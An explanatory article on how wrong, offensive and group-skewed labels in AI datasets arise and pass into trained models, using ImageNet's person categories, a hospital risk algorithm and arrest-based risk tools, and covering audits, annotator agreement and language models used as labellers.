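# Harmful and Wrong Labels in AI Datasets: How They Arise, How They Reach Trained Models, and How to Find and Fix Them

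## What labels are, and how a bad one reaches a model's output

Most AI systems learn from examples that a person or a machine has labelled, such as a photograph labelled "cashier", a comment labelled "toxic" or a loan record labelled "repaid". Some labels are wrong, some insult the people they describe, some are skewed against a group, and models trained on them tend to repeat all three. A well-known case is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train image-recognition systems. The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined its pictures of people. Their *Excavating AI* describes a photograph of a woman smiling in a bikini, labelled "slattern, slut, slovenly woman, trollop", and lists "convict" among the other categories. They trained a system on only the person categories and put it online as ImageNet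 Roulette, where anybody could upload a selfie. Newcomb (2019), in *ImageNet Roulette Highlights Bias in A.I. See For Yourself*, reported that people with darker skin got back the labels "convict" and "wrongdoer, offender".

An *example* is one item in a dataset, such as a photograph, a comment or a patient's record. Its *label* is the answer stored with it. The *annotator* is the person or system that assigned the label, such as a doctor, a crowd worker paid by the piece, or another model. A *classifier* is a model that picks from a fixed list of labels, usually by giving each one a probability. Developers fit a model to the *training set* and then measure its performance on a *test set* of examples they held back. Test labels often come from the same annotators as training labels, so a fault in one set is likely to appear in the other.

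### How training copies the recorded label

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to lower a *loss*: a score for how badly the model's probabilities fit the labels. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. For N training examples with inputs x and recorded labels ỹ, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i)$$

where θ stands for the parameters. In words: look up the probability that the model gives to each recorded label, take its logarithm, average over the examples and change the sign. An example whose recorded label gets a probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to the sum. If the recorded label gets only 0.01, the contribution is 4.6. The way to lower the loss is therefore to raise the probability of whatever label is on file.

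Cross-entropy compares the model's output with the recorded label, whether or not that label is correct. Suppose a model correctly gives 0.99 to "doctor" for a photograph that an annotator labelled "nurse". The loss on that photograph is large, so training strongly adjusts the model towards the wrong answer. One such photograph among thousands may have little effect, because the correctly labelled ones counteract it. But suppose the model can't distinguish between a hundred photographs of doctors, and annotators labelled 70 of them "doctor" and 30 "nurse". Cross-entropy is then lowest when the model gives 0.7 to "doctor" and 0.3 to "nurse", so the model learns to reproduce the annotators' error rate.

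In general, a flexible enough model trained on unlimited data with faulty labels learns the probability of the *recorded* label given the input. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, derive this from the fact that cross-entropy is "strictly proper", meaning that its only minimum lies at the actual probabilities of the labels in the data. In practice, a large network can go beyond learning these probabilities and memorise individual wrong labels, which is one reason stopping training early often helps.

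### Wrong, offensive and skewed labels

A wrong label, or *label error*, is one that differs from the answer careful reviewers would agree on. For example, a clerk might click "defaulted" when they meant to click "repaid". Finding the record and entering the right answer fixes the error, which is simple but laborious.

Offensive labels are a different problem because there may be no correct label to replace them with. ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. They then searched for each noun on image search engines and paid crowd workers to verify the results (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024, *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*). Crawford and Paglen found a picture of a young man drinking beer under "alcoholic, alky, dipsomaniac, boozer, lush, soaker, souse". The worker who approved it may have followed the instructions. The category itself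 needs to be removed, because the label is accurate by the dataset's own rules and a second worker with the same instructions might well confirm it.

Labels can be skewed across a dataset even when each one is accurate. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of arrest records. Police tend to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which skews American crime data against Black citizens. Medical records have a similar problem when patients lack access to good care and doctors miss their illnesses. Because each entry can correctly record an arrest or the lack of a diagnosis, someone who checks entries against the paperwork one at a time will find nothing to correct. To detect the skew, an auditor has to compare groups and have outside evidence of how much crime or illness there really was. Fixing it may mean recording something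 other than arrests or diagnoses.

A single label can have more than one fault. Google Photos once tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas", which was false and, given the history of that comparison, degrading. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) observes that the tag and the picture were a problem only in combination. Deleting every racial slur from the list of permitted tags would therefore not have prevented the error.

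### Random, class-conditional and biased noise

Researchers refer to label errors collectively as *noise* and classify it by what the chance of an error depends on. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) describes the main types of noise for problems with two possible labels.

*Random noise* affects every example with the same probability, so a single number describes it. For example, a clerk might mistype one loan record in twenty, regardless of whose it is.

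*Class-conditional noise* depends on the true answer, so describing it takes two error rates, one for each direction. In a survey of who receives food stamps, recipients might be recorded as non-recipients more often than the reverse.

*Biased noise* also depends on the group, so errors are more frequent, or run in one direction, for some groups. Jackson and colleagues give the example of high blood pressure. Patients in poor areas see doctors less, so more of their cases go into the data as healthy. The opposite error is also possible, since clinicians who expect diabetes in heavy patients may record it where it is absent. Other papers call this "label bias" or "group-dependent noise", and *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) extends the idea to systematic errors from one annotator, tool or protocol.

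Random label noise often changes a classifier's decisions surprisingly little. If each label in a two-class dataset is flipped with probability 0.2, an input whose true label is certain has the right label on record 80 percent of the time, so a well-fitted model gives that label a probability of 0.8 instead of 1. Every probability moves towards one half, but none crosses it, so a classifier that picks the more likely label makes the same choices as before. Olmin and Lindsten show this on a small artificial dataset. A model trained with a fifth of the labels flipped gave wrong confidence estimates but still scored 0.984 on clean test data, against 0.992 for a model trained on clean labels.

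When the flip rates differ, decisions can change too. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the formula for two classes. If p is the true probability of the positive label, a the share of true negatives recorded as positive, and b the share of true positives recorded as negative, then the model learns (1 − a − b)p + a. Suppose every loan applicant has a 0.7 chance of repaying, but 30 percent of the repayers in one group are recorded as defaulters and none of its defaulters are recorded as repayers. The model learns 0.49 for that group, so a lender who approves anyone above 0.5 rejects them.

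Experiments are consistent with the algebra. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the diseased chest X-rays from women as healthy, in the training data only. On unaltered test scans, the gap between the shares of sick men and sick women that the model detected grew from 1 percentage point to 9. Jackson and colleagues tested 22 kinds of model and found that many kept most of their performance under heavy random noise, but that biased noise in under 10 percent of the labels could cause substantial losses. A low error rate averaged over a whole dataset is therefore weak evidence of safety, because it can hide a much higher rate in a small group.

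### Error rates and calibration by group

An auditor checks whether a model treats groups differently by counting its errors separately for each group. The *false positive rate* is the share of truly negative examples that the model marks as positive. The *false negative rate* is the share of truly positive examples that it misses. In an invented example, an auditor runs a *toxicity classifier*, a model that scores text for abuse, on 1,000 comments from each of two groups of writers.

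| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, flagged | 160 | 192 |
| Toxic, missed | 40 | 8 |
| Harmless, flagged | 40 | 72 |
| Harmless, left alone | 760 | 728 |
| False positive rate | 40/800 = 5% | 72/800 = 9% |
| False negative rate | 40/200 = 20% | 8/200 = 4% |

The classifier makes 80 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is 92 percent for both, and an auditor who checked only accuracy would not notice a problem. But it removes harmless comments by group B's writers almost twice as often as those by group A's, and group A's readers see far more abuse that it failed to remove.

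*Calibration* is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Suppose this classifier gives every comment it flags a 0.80 probability of being toxic, and every other comment 0.05. In group A, 160 of the 200 flagged comments (80 percent) and 40 of the 800 others (5 percent) are toxic, so both probabilities are accurate. In group B, 192 of the 264 flagged comments (about 73 percent) and about 1 percent of the others are toxic. The 0.80 score therefore overstates the probability that a flagged comment in group B is toxic, and a moderator who relies on it will be too harsh there.

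All of these figures depend on knowing which comments are truly toxic, which in practice means trusting the test set's labels. If the annotators shared the classifier's prejudice and marked group B's 72 harmless flagged comments as toxic, the audit would report a false positive rate of zero for group B, and the group treated worse would appear to be treated better. Random label errors can also distort an audit. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, kept their models fixed and flipped test labels at random. In every dataset, the measured calibration error changed more for the smallest group than for the largest. On one income-prediction task, flipping 10 percent of the labels changed this error by at least 20 percent.

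### Harm to standing and harm to what people receive

A mislabelled loan record can lead a lender to refuse somebody a loan. Researchers call this loss of a resource or an opportunity an *allocative* harm. Labelling a holiday photograph "slattern" is a *representational* harm, which damages how people see a group and so its place in society. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) identify hiring, lending, criminal justice and medicine as the usual settings for allocative questions, and argue that systems that generate text and images have made representational questions more urgent. Deleting a post can cause both kinds of harm. The writer loses a place to speak, and if the classifier keeps deleting a community's ordinary speech, it also marks that speech as abuse.

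The error rates in the table suit allocative harm fairly well, because each error is a person who went without something or a comment that was removed, but they can miss representational harm entirely. Katzman and colleagues discuss image-tagging systems that tend to tag men by their jobs and women by their looks. Every tag could be correct, and the set would still suggest that what matters about men is their work and what matters about women is their appearance. Engelmann and Susser argue that because groups change and disagree about themselves, there is often no settled standard for calling a depiction inaccurate, and that an accurate one can still help keep a group in a lower place. They would instead ask whether a depiction leaves people able to take part in society as equals. That seems the better question, but it is much harder to quantify. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a survey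 of ways to evaluate AI systems, counts 198 measures that bear on allocative harm and 104 that bear on representational harm.

A repair for one harm can also cause another. Removing a tag such as "menorah" stops a system from applying it wrongly, but leaves Jewish objects unlabeled in a system that may still label Christian ones. Katzman and colleagues think the right choice depends on who will read the output. A social media company might sensibly drop a risky tag, but the makers of a tool that describes pictures to blind people might decide that leaving a group out is worse than an occasional mistake.

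## Checking what a label measures and who or what assigned it

Datasets usually come with very little information about where their labels came from, so an auditor first has to reconstruct how the makers produced them. The auditor needs to know what the makers wanted to measure, what they recorded in its place, the exact question and instructions, who or what answered, and how several answers became one label. Documentation may supply some of this. For the rest, the auditor has to ask for the original instructions and the individual answers from before anyone merged them. It makes sense to start with the choice of quantity, because checking whether the labels were recorded correctly is of little use if they measure the wrong thing.

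### Health spending as a stand-in for health

A *proxy label* is a recorded quantity used in place of the one of interest. The best-documented case comes from American hospitals, which offer patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so many hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict what their care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the extra help and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

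The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were sicker on average than White patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

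Yet the model's makers had trained it to predict cost, and its predictions were well calibrated for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The fault was in using cost as the label, because Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices.

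Even a model that predicted every patient's costs to the dollar would have been unfair. If a White patient will cost $20,000, an equally ill Black patient will cost $18,199, and the cut-off for help is $19,000, only the White patient gets help, although both predictions are correct. Predicting spending more accurately can't fix this, because the difference is in the spending itself.

Of the patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7 percent were Black. To see how many Black patients the software had passed over, the researchers simulated a correction. They took the White patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the White patient was healthier, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose to 46.5 percent in this simulation, but no trained model achieved that. The swaps relied on knowing how ill patients turned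 out to be, and they only replaced White patients with Black ones.

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. The results from these models are a better guide to what fixing a label can do.

| Label used in training | Black share of the highest-risk 3 percent | Share of all costs that this group generated |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
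| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share but made predictions of spending somewhat worse. The manufacturer then confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84 percent. Doctors' judgement had done much less to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

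To find a fault like this, an auditor needs a second measure of what the label is supposed to represent. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals use it, requires that this measure not be derived from the training label or the data behind it, that a clinician be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than use of services, and that it come from outside the data that feed the model. A count of hospital visits fails because whatever keeps patients from spending money on care also keeps them from visiting. Even a count of chronic illnesses is imperfect, since it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap was wider than the one Obermeyer and colleagues found.

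*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test for the same suspicion. The auditor names one outcome that the model should predict and one that it should not, recalibrates the model's scores for each, and compares the losses. For the hospital software, the two might be serious illness and high spending. The model passes only if its loss is clearly lower on the outcome it should predict. In an admissions example, a model passed when the other outcome was applicants' gender but failed when it was their race. A failure is inconclusive, because the test can miss a real difference. Coston also describes a British system for detecting welfare fraud that used any inaccuracy in a claim as a proxy for fraud, so it counted honest mistakes as fraud.

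### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Courts in most American states use risk assessment tools to help make decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. The tools are meant to estimate whether someone will commit another crime, but developers train and test them on whether the police arrested people again. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) traces the bias of COMPAS, one of the best-known tools, to this human choice of label.

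Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure how much the choice matters. They calculated the scores of four tools for people in the arrest records of Harris County, Texas. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. The researchers then used each group's arrest rates from national surveys to estimate how many offences the police had missed. For example, if police make an arrest for one in ten offences of some kind, five arrests imply about fifty offences. When they matched people on these estimated offences, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points. The added offences are simulated, and national rates may not fit one Texas county, so these larger figures are rough.

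Arrest records can overstate or understate offending by Black people relative to White people, depending on the crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, compared violent crimes known to the police in 16 states with the arrests that followed. After allowing for differences between states, they found that police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, police generally arrested White offenders at higher rates, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into the less serious crimes against Black victims, and that communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less. They cite ample evidence of the opposite pattern for drug and traffic offences, which police actively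 look for. Applying the same correction for race to all arrest labels would therefore improve some and make others worse.

When a label is a bad proxy, the common advice to give a model all the available data can also fail. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) describe two hypothetical people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime itself, the person living there has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model trained on arrests instead learns that living there raises the risk. Leaving out the neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting crime, even though it becomes worse at predicting arrests.

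The same thing happened in a synthetic version of the hospital data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs, one on current health alone and the other also on past costs and demographic details. The model trained on current health alone found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

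### How the annotation task creates errors

Some labels come from bills and arrest records, which exist before anyone thinks of training a model on them. When developers pay people to label data, the wording of the question and the layout of the screen also affect the answers.

Vague instructions are the simplest problem. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, randomly gave 307 annotators clear rules, incomplete rules or general standards for labelling images. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a clear rule, for example, while a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard. Annotators with clear rules were 14 percent more accurate than those with standards. A £3 bonus for accuracy, on top of a £4.50 fee, raised accuracy by only 3 percent. Annotators with both clear rules and the bonus labelled about 87 percent of the images correctly, but they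 took about a third longer than the fastest group.

Some labelling forms allow only one answer when two are true. An earlier project made annotators choose between "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" for each of 25,000 tweets, though a tweet can be both hateful and offensive. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people relabel 3,000 of these tweets and allowed them to pick both. They also tested five layouts of the form, using the same tweets and definitions in each. Annotators called 51.6 percent of the tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, and 59.0 percent when they judged a whole batch for offensiveness and then went through it again for hate speech. The share labelled as hate speech ranged from 26.8 to 33.5 percent across the five layouts.

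People also save effort by settling for an answer that seems good enough, and "yes" is often the easiest. Asking workers to confirm a suggested label, as ImageNet's makers did, encourages this. One way to detect it is to ask half the annotators whether a comment is acceptable and the other half whether it is unacceptable. If 70 percent say yes to the first question and 40 percent to the second, the answers add up to 110 percent, so some people are agreeing with whatever they read.

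Forcing people to answer every question may not help. *Much Ado About Time* (2016) compared two forms for labelling the actions in 100 videos. Workers ticked the actions they saw on one form, and had to click yes or no for every listed action on the other. With the yes-or-no form, they took 2.2 minutes per video instead of 1.6 and found 55.7 percent of the actions instead of 63.3 percent. More of the actions they reported were wrong, too.

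Pay and working conditions also affect label quality. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, notes that a flat fee per item rewards speed and leaves careful workers earning very little per hour. Strict time limits lower performance, and long sessions without breaks make answers more erratic. An auditor should therefore ask how long each label took and what the worker earned for it. If thousands of labels took two seconds each, the written instructions probably had little influence on them.

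### Gold-standard questions and repeated labels

One common check on annotators is the *gold-standard question*, an item whose answer experts have already settled. Developers mix these items into the ordinary work and count how often each annotator gets them right. They should count separately for each correct label, because if only 5 of 100 gold-standard comments are toxic, an annotator who labels everything non-toxic scores 95 percent without catching any abuse. The experts' answers also need to be right. If the experts misread a dialect, the check will penalise annotators who understand it.

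The other check is to have several people label each item and take the majority answer. Suppose each annotator is right 80 percent of the time and they err independently. The majority of three is then right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896 of cases, or about 90 percent. But suppose most annotators misunderstand one kind of comment, so that each is right only 40 percent of the time. The majority of three is then right in just 35 percent of cases, and adding more annotators makes it worse. Voting therefore reinforces mistakes that most annotators make. The majority label also doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed, so an auditor should ask for the individual answers.

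### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two annotators will agree on some items by luck, especially if one answer is much more common than the other. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters label 100 comments as follows.

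| | Second rater: toxic | Second rater: fine |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: toxic | 20 | 10 |
| First rater: fine | 10 | 60 |

Two raters agree on 80 of 100 comments, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. Each calls 30 percent of the comments toxic. If they did so at random, both would say "toxic" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the comments and both would say "fine" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the raters achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If each rater had called half the comments toxic, the same 80 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

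A high kappa does not show that the labels are correct. Suppose two raters label 100 comments. They agree that 28 are toxic and 68 are fine, and each calls toxic 2 comments that the other calls fine. Their kappa is about 0.90, which is high. But if both raters mistake a dialect for abuse, 20 of the 28 comments they agree are toxic could be harmless remarks in that dialect. Kappa compares the raters only with each other, so it can't detect a prejudice they share.

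### Labels from instruments and medical reports

Some labels come from a device's readings, and the device can be biased. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and they read too high on darker skin. *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025) cites research showing that these devices miss dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Any label based on the readings has the same fault.

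Medical images often get their labels from software that processes the radiologist's written report. Ceccon and colleagues' experiment on images of sick men and women used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health that were labeled this way. The software searches for disease names, but it also has to interpret the sentences that contain them. "No sign of pneumonia" should produce a negative label, while "cannot exclude pneumonia" has no obvious label. If the radiologist leaves out a finding because it is old and familiar, the software may record it as absent.

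Checking labels that software extracted from radiology reports takes two samples. In one, people read the reports to see whether the software extracted the diagnoses correctly. In the other, radiologists look at the scans again to see whether the reports were right. Software could pass the first check and still produce a wrong label wherever a report missed a diagnosis. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that recorded diagnoses depend partly on a clinic's resources and on the social setting in which doctors make their judgements, so the quality of the reports may differ between patient groups.

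### Language models as annotators

Developers now often use a language model to assign labels, which works fairly well when questions have definite answers. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether another model had solved mathematics problems correctly. Human markers agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9 to 94.8 percent of the answers, depending on the problem set. For the first model studied, the paper used machine labels for training and human labels for testing. For the second, it used machine labels for both, so any mistake that GPT-4o mini made consistently would have counted as correct.

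Offensiveness is harder to judge. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from the layout experiment. They used 12 versions of the task, which varied whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, whether it judged hate speech and offensiveness together, and whether it had to state its confidence. The median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the same version (in a form of kappa that allows for three runs), 0.76 between versions, and 0.54 against the majority of human annotators. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent, depending on the model and version. Consistent labels from the same prompt are therefore little evidence that the labels are right.

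The majority label from human annotators can also be wrong. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, majority labels for hate speech from different layouts agreed at only about 0.5 to 0.6 on a measure similar to kappa, so people were less consistent than the models on individual tweets. But the overall share of tweets labelled as hate speech varied almost twice as much between versions for the models as between layouts for people. The versions were not identical, so this comparison is loose. A plausible explanation is that people's errors were scattered and partly cancelled out, while a model's errors ran in one direction. Errors in one direction are more likely to change a trained classifier's decisions.

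A model's stated confidence is not enough to check its labels. Reiter and colleagues found that stated confidence matched a model's agreement with itself better than its agreement with people. They also found that asking the model to state its confidence raised the share of tweets it labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

Small errors of this sort can overturn a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The strongest models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and smaller ones about half the time. Usually, the error was missing a real effect. The risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed well. Using only 100 human labels produced false positives about 10 percent of the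 time, compared with 30 to 40 percent when the researchers mixed human and machine labels without a statistical correction.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to these problems. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that the choice of model and prompt changed how often a concept appeared in the labels and what the label effectively meant, and that standard performance scores did not show this. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of whether language models lean towards socially acceptable answers, recommends using a human-labelled sample to measure the error rate separately for each true answer. An auditor concerned about fairness should also measure it for each group.

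Models trained on machine-made labels should inherit the labels' faults, since the training loss treats them like any other labels. The most direct evidence so far comes from human labels. Kern and colleagues trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each layout. For offensiveness, the one-screen layout produced the most unusual labels, and the classifiers trained on them made the most unusual predictions. Their agreement with the other classifiers was 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among the others. The pattern was less clear for hate speech.

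Reiter and colleagues trained no classifiers on their machine-made labels, so they could not say how much of the variation would carry over to trained models. A developer can test this on a small scale by labelling the same data with two reasonable prompts, training a model on each set of labels, and comparing the models' errors on a human-labelled test set. The developer needs a record of the prompts, the model version and the number of items per request, all of which Reiter and colleagues recommend publishing with the labels.

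## Finding and removing offensive categories and captions

The insults in ImageNet were in its list of categories before annotators saw any photographs, so clearer instructions and better pay would not have kept them out. Cleaning up such a dataset means reviewing the list and deciding which categories should exist. That is feasible for a few thousand nouns, but much harder for datasets that use captions from the web as labels, because nobody can read billions of captions.

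### How slurs became ImageNet categories

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, which psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began compiling in 1985. WordNet arranges groups of synonyms in a hierarchy, so that "coffee table" comes under "table". ImageNet's makers turned 21,841 of these groups into categories. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), which two of those makers co-wrote, re-examined the 2,832 categories that describe people, which hold about 8 percent of ImageNet's images.

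The makers' software sent the words for each category to several image search engines, in several languages. Search engines at the time relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about one result in ten showed the right thing. To remove the rest, the makers hired more than 50,000 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw one category, its definition and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that matched. A picture entered the dataset once enough workers had clicked on it.

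Workers could reject a picture but not a category, so a slur became a label once enough workers agreed that pictures matched it.

In 2009 the makers tried to keep slurs out by dropping every group of nouns whose WordNet definition included "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". This missed insults that WordNet's editors hadn't marked, and groups in which a fairly neutral word had insulting synonyms, such as "alcoholic" with "boozer" and "lush". Words also pick up new meanings after the editors have defined them. And no dictionary would mark "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist" as derogatory, though people may reasonably object when a machine applies either label to their photograph.

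### Sorting the person categories

Yang and colleagues began with the category names alone. Twelve graduate students from their department, from four countries, marked each category as offensive, sensitive or safe. "Offensive" covered slurs and profanity. "Sensitive" covered nationality, religion, politics and gender, along with anything people would not like to be called, such as "thief". The students had to read each definition, because a name like "lightweight" can mean a wrestler or a person of no importance. The procedure favoured removal, since every category started out marked as offensive and students were told not to mark it safe if they could think of any reason against including it.

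The students flagged 1,593 categories as unsafe, including some that are not slurs, such as "theist" and "Anglo-Saxon". A strict rule seems sensible here, because an image dataset loses little without a category for theists. The panel is a weaker point, because twelve students in one department could easily have missed an insult that a different group would recognise. Research on swearing that the team cites found that people's sense of what is offensive depends heavily on context and on their own gender and race. The team planned to let visitors to ImageNet's website report other unsafe categories.

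The second filter concerned *imageability*, or how easily a word calls up a mental picture. A category with a harmless name can still cause harm if photographs can't show it. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian". Most people from the Bahamas look like anyone else in a photograph, but search engines tend to return distinctive pictures, so the results showed people in traditional costume. Those pictures were also the easiest for workers to agree on. ImageNet's makers had required more agreement for harder categories, which reduced wrong pictures but favoured stereotypical ones.

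To find such categories, the researchers asked crowd workers to rate how easy each of the 1,239 safe categories was to picture, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). They mixed in gold-standard questions with obvious answers, such as 5 for "skier" and 1 for "agnostic", and discarded all ratings from workers whose answers to these were too far off. They stopped collecting ratings for a category once the three latest were all within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones. Categories that workers disagreed on therefore needed more ratings than clear ones, and the average was 8.8 per category.

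The median score was 2.60. The team recommended training only on categories that scored at least 4, such as "cashier" (4.20) and "rock star" (4.86). "Bookworm" (3.77) and "job candidate" (2.64) scored too low.

| Person categories in ImageNet | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, imageability below 4 | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe, imageability 4 or above | 158 | 133,697 |
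| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

Only about one category in eighteen passed both filters. But this had little effect on most published research, because researchers mainly use a subset of 1,000 categories from ImageNet's annual competition. That subset has only three categories of people, "scuba diver", "bridegroom" and "baseball player", and all three passed.

### What imageability scores miss

Yang and colleagues then tested whether a model finds imageable categories easier to recognise. They chose 143 safe categories with at least 1,000 images each and trained a standard image classifier on 700 images from each. It correctly classified 63.8 percent of test images in categories scoring 4 or above for imageability and 53.0 percent in the rest. Higher accuracy on the less imageable categories would have been worrying, because it could have meant that the model had learned simple stereotypes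 for categories nobody can really see. The correlation between imageability and accuracy was 0.23, so imageability accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy.

Two categories help explain why the link is so weak. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored only 2.5 for imageability, yet the classifier got 89 percent of its images right. This was partly because some workers had overlooked the definition and approved pictures of ancient objects, which are easy to tell from pictures of people. "Bridegroom" scored a perfect 5, but the classifier got only 40 percent right, mainly because WordNet has two bridegroom categories with slightly different definitions. Accuracy on images from the same source is therefore poor evidence that a category is sound.

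"Daughter" also scored 5, although a photograph can't show that a woman is somebody's daughter. Raters may have pictured their own. The score is a proxy label that uses how easily raters can imagine a category to estimate how easily they could see it in a photograph. It can also be too low. "Cotter", a Scottish farm tenant, scored 1.70 while "peasant" scored 3.36, probably because few raters knew the word. Asking raters which visible feature identifies a member of the category would be more direct. They could name skis for "skier", but for "daughter" they could name nothing except that she is female.

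The categories that passed both filters still had skewed pictures. The team checked 100 images from each of 139 of them, and on average only 6.2 percent showed someone with dark skin, compared with 66.4 percent for "rapper". The researchers proposed a tool that would balance the pictures in a category by removing some from the larger groups. They decided against publishing the annotations of skin colour, gender and age, because a wrong guess could distress the person in the photograph.

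### ImageNet Roulette and the case against classifying people

ImageNet Roulette, an online tool that Crawford and Paglen released in 2019, looked for a face in the user's photograph and gave it one of more than 2,500 person labels from ImageNet. Its page, *ImageNet Roulette*, warned that the tool "regularly returns racist, misogynistic and cruel results". The page also shows absurd labels, such as "nonsmoker", "alliterator" and "psycholinguist", which cannot be determined from a face.

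The ImageNet team's study was already well under way before this publicity. By their own account, Yang and colleagues started it on 1 September 2018, disabled downloads of everything except the competition subset in January 2019, and submitted their paper that August. They announced the planned removals on 17 September 2019, two days before *Excavating AI* appeared. In that essay, Crawford and Paglen note that the person images had begun to disappear in January. They also thank Olga Russakovsky, one of the ImageNet researchers, so the two groups had been in contact.

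The artists took the tool offline on 27 September. In a statement printed in The Art Newspaper (2019), they applauded the removals as a first step but said the removals came "after ten years of leaving ImageNet as it was". That description overlooks the 2009 filter and the year of work before the announcement.

Crawford and Paglen mainly object to labelling people from photographs at all. A category such as "debtor" or "snob" assumes that debts or snobbery are visible in a person's appearance. They compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face. ImageNet even had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, a difference in rank that isn't visible in a photograph. They also argue that any list of human types reflects the politics of whoever wrote it, so deleting the offensive words can't make it neutral. For example, WordNet's hierarchy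 placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", which was itself under "sensualist", and a filter that checks one word at a time would not correct that arrangement.

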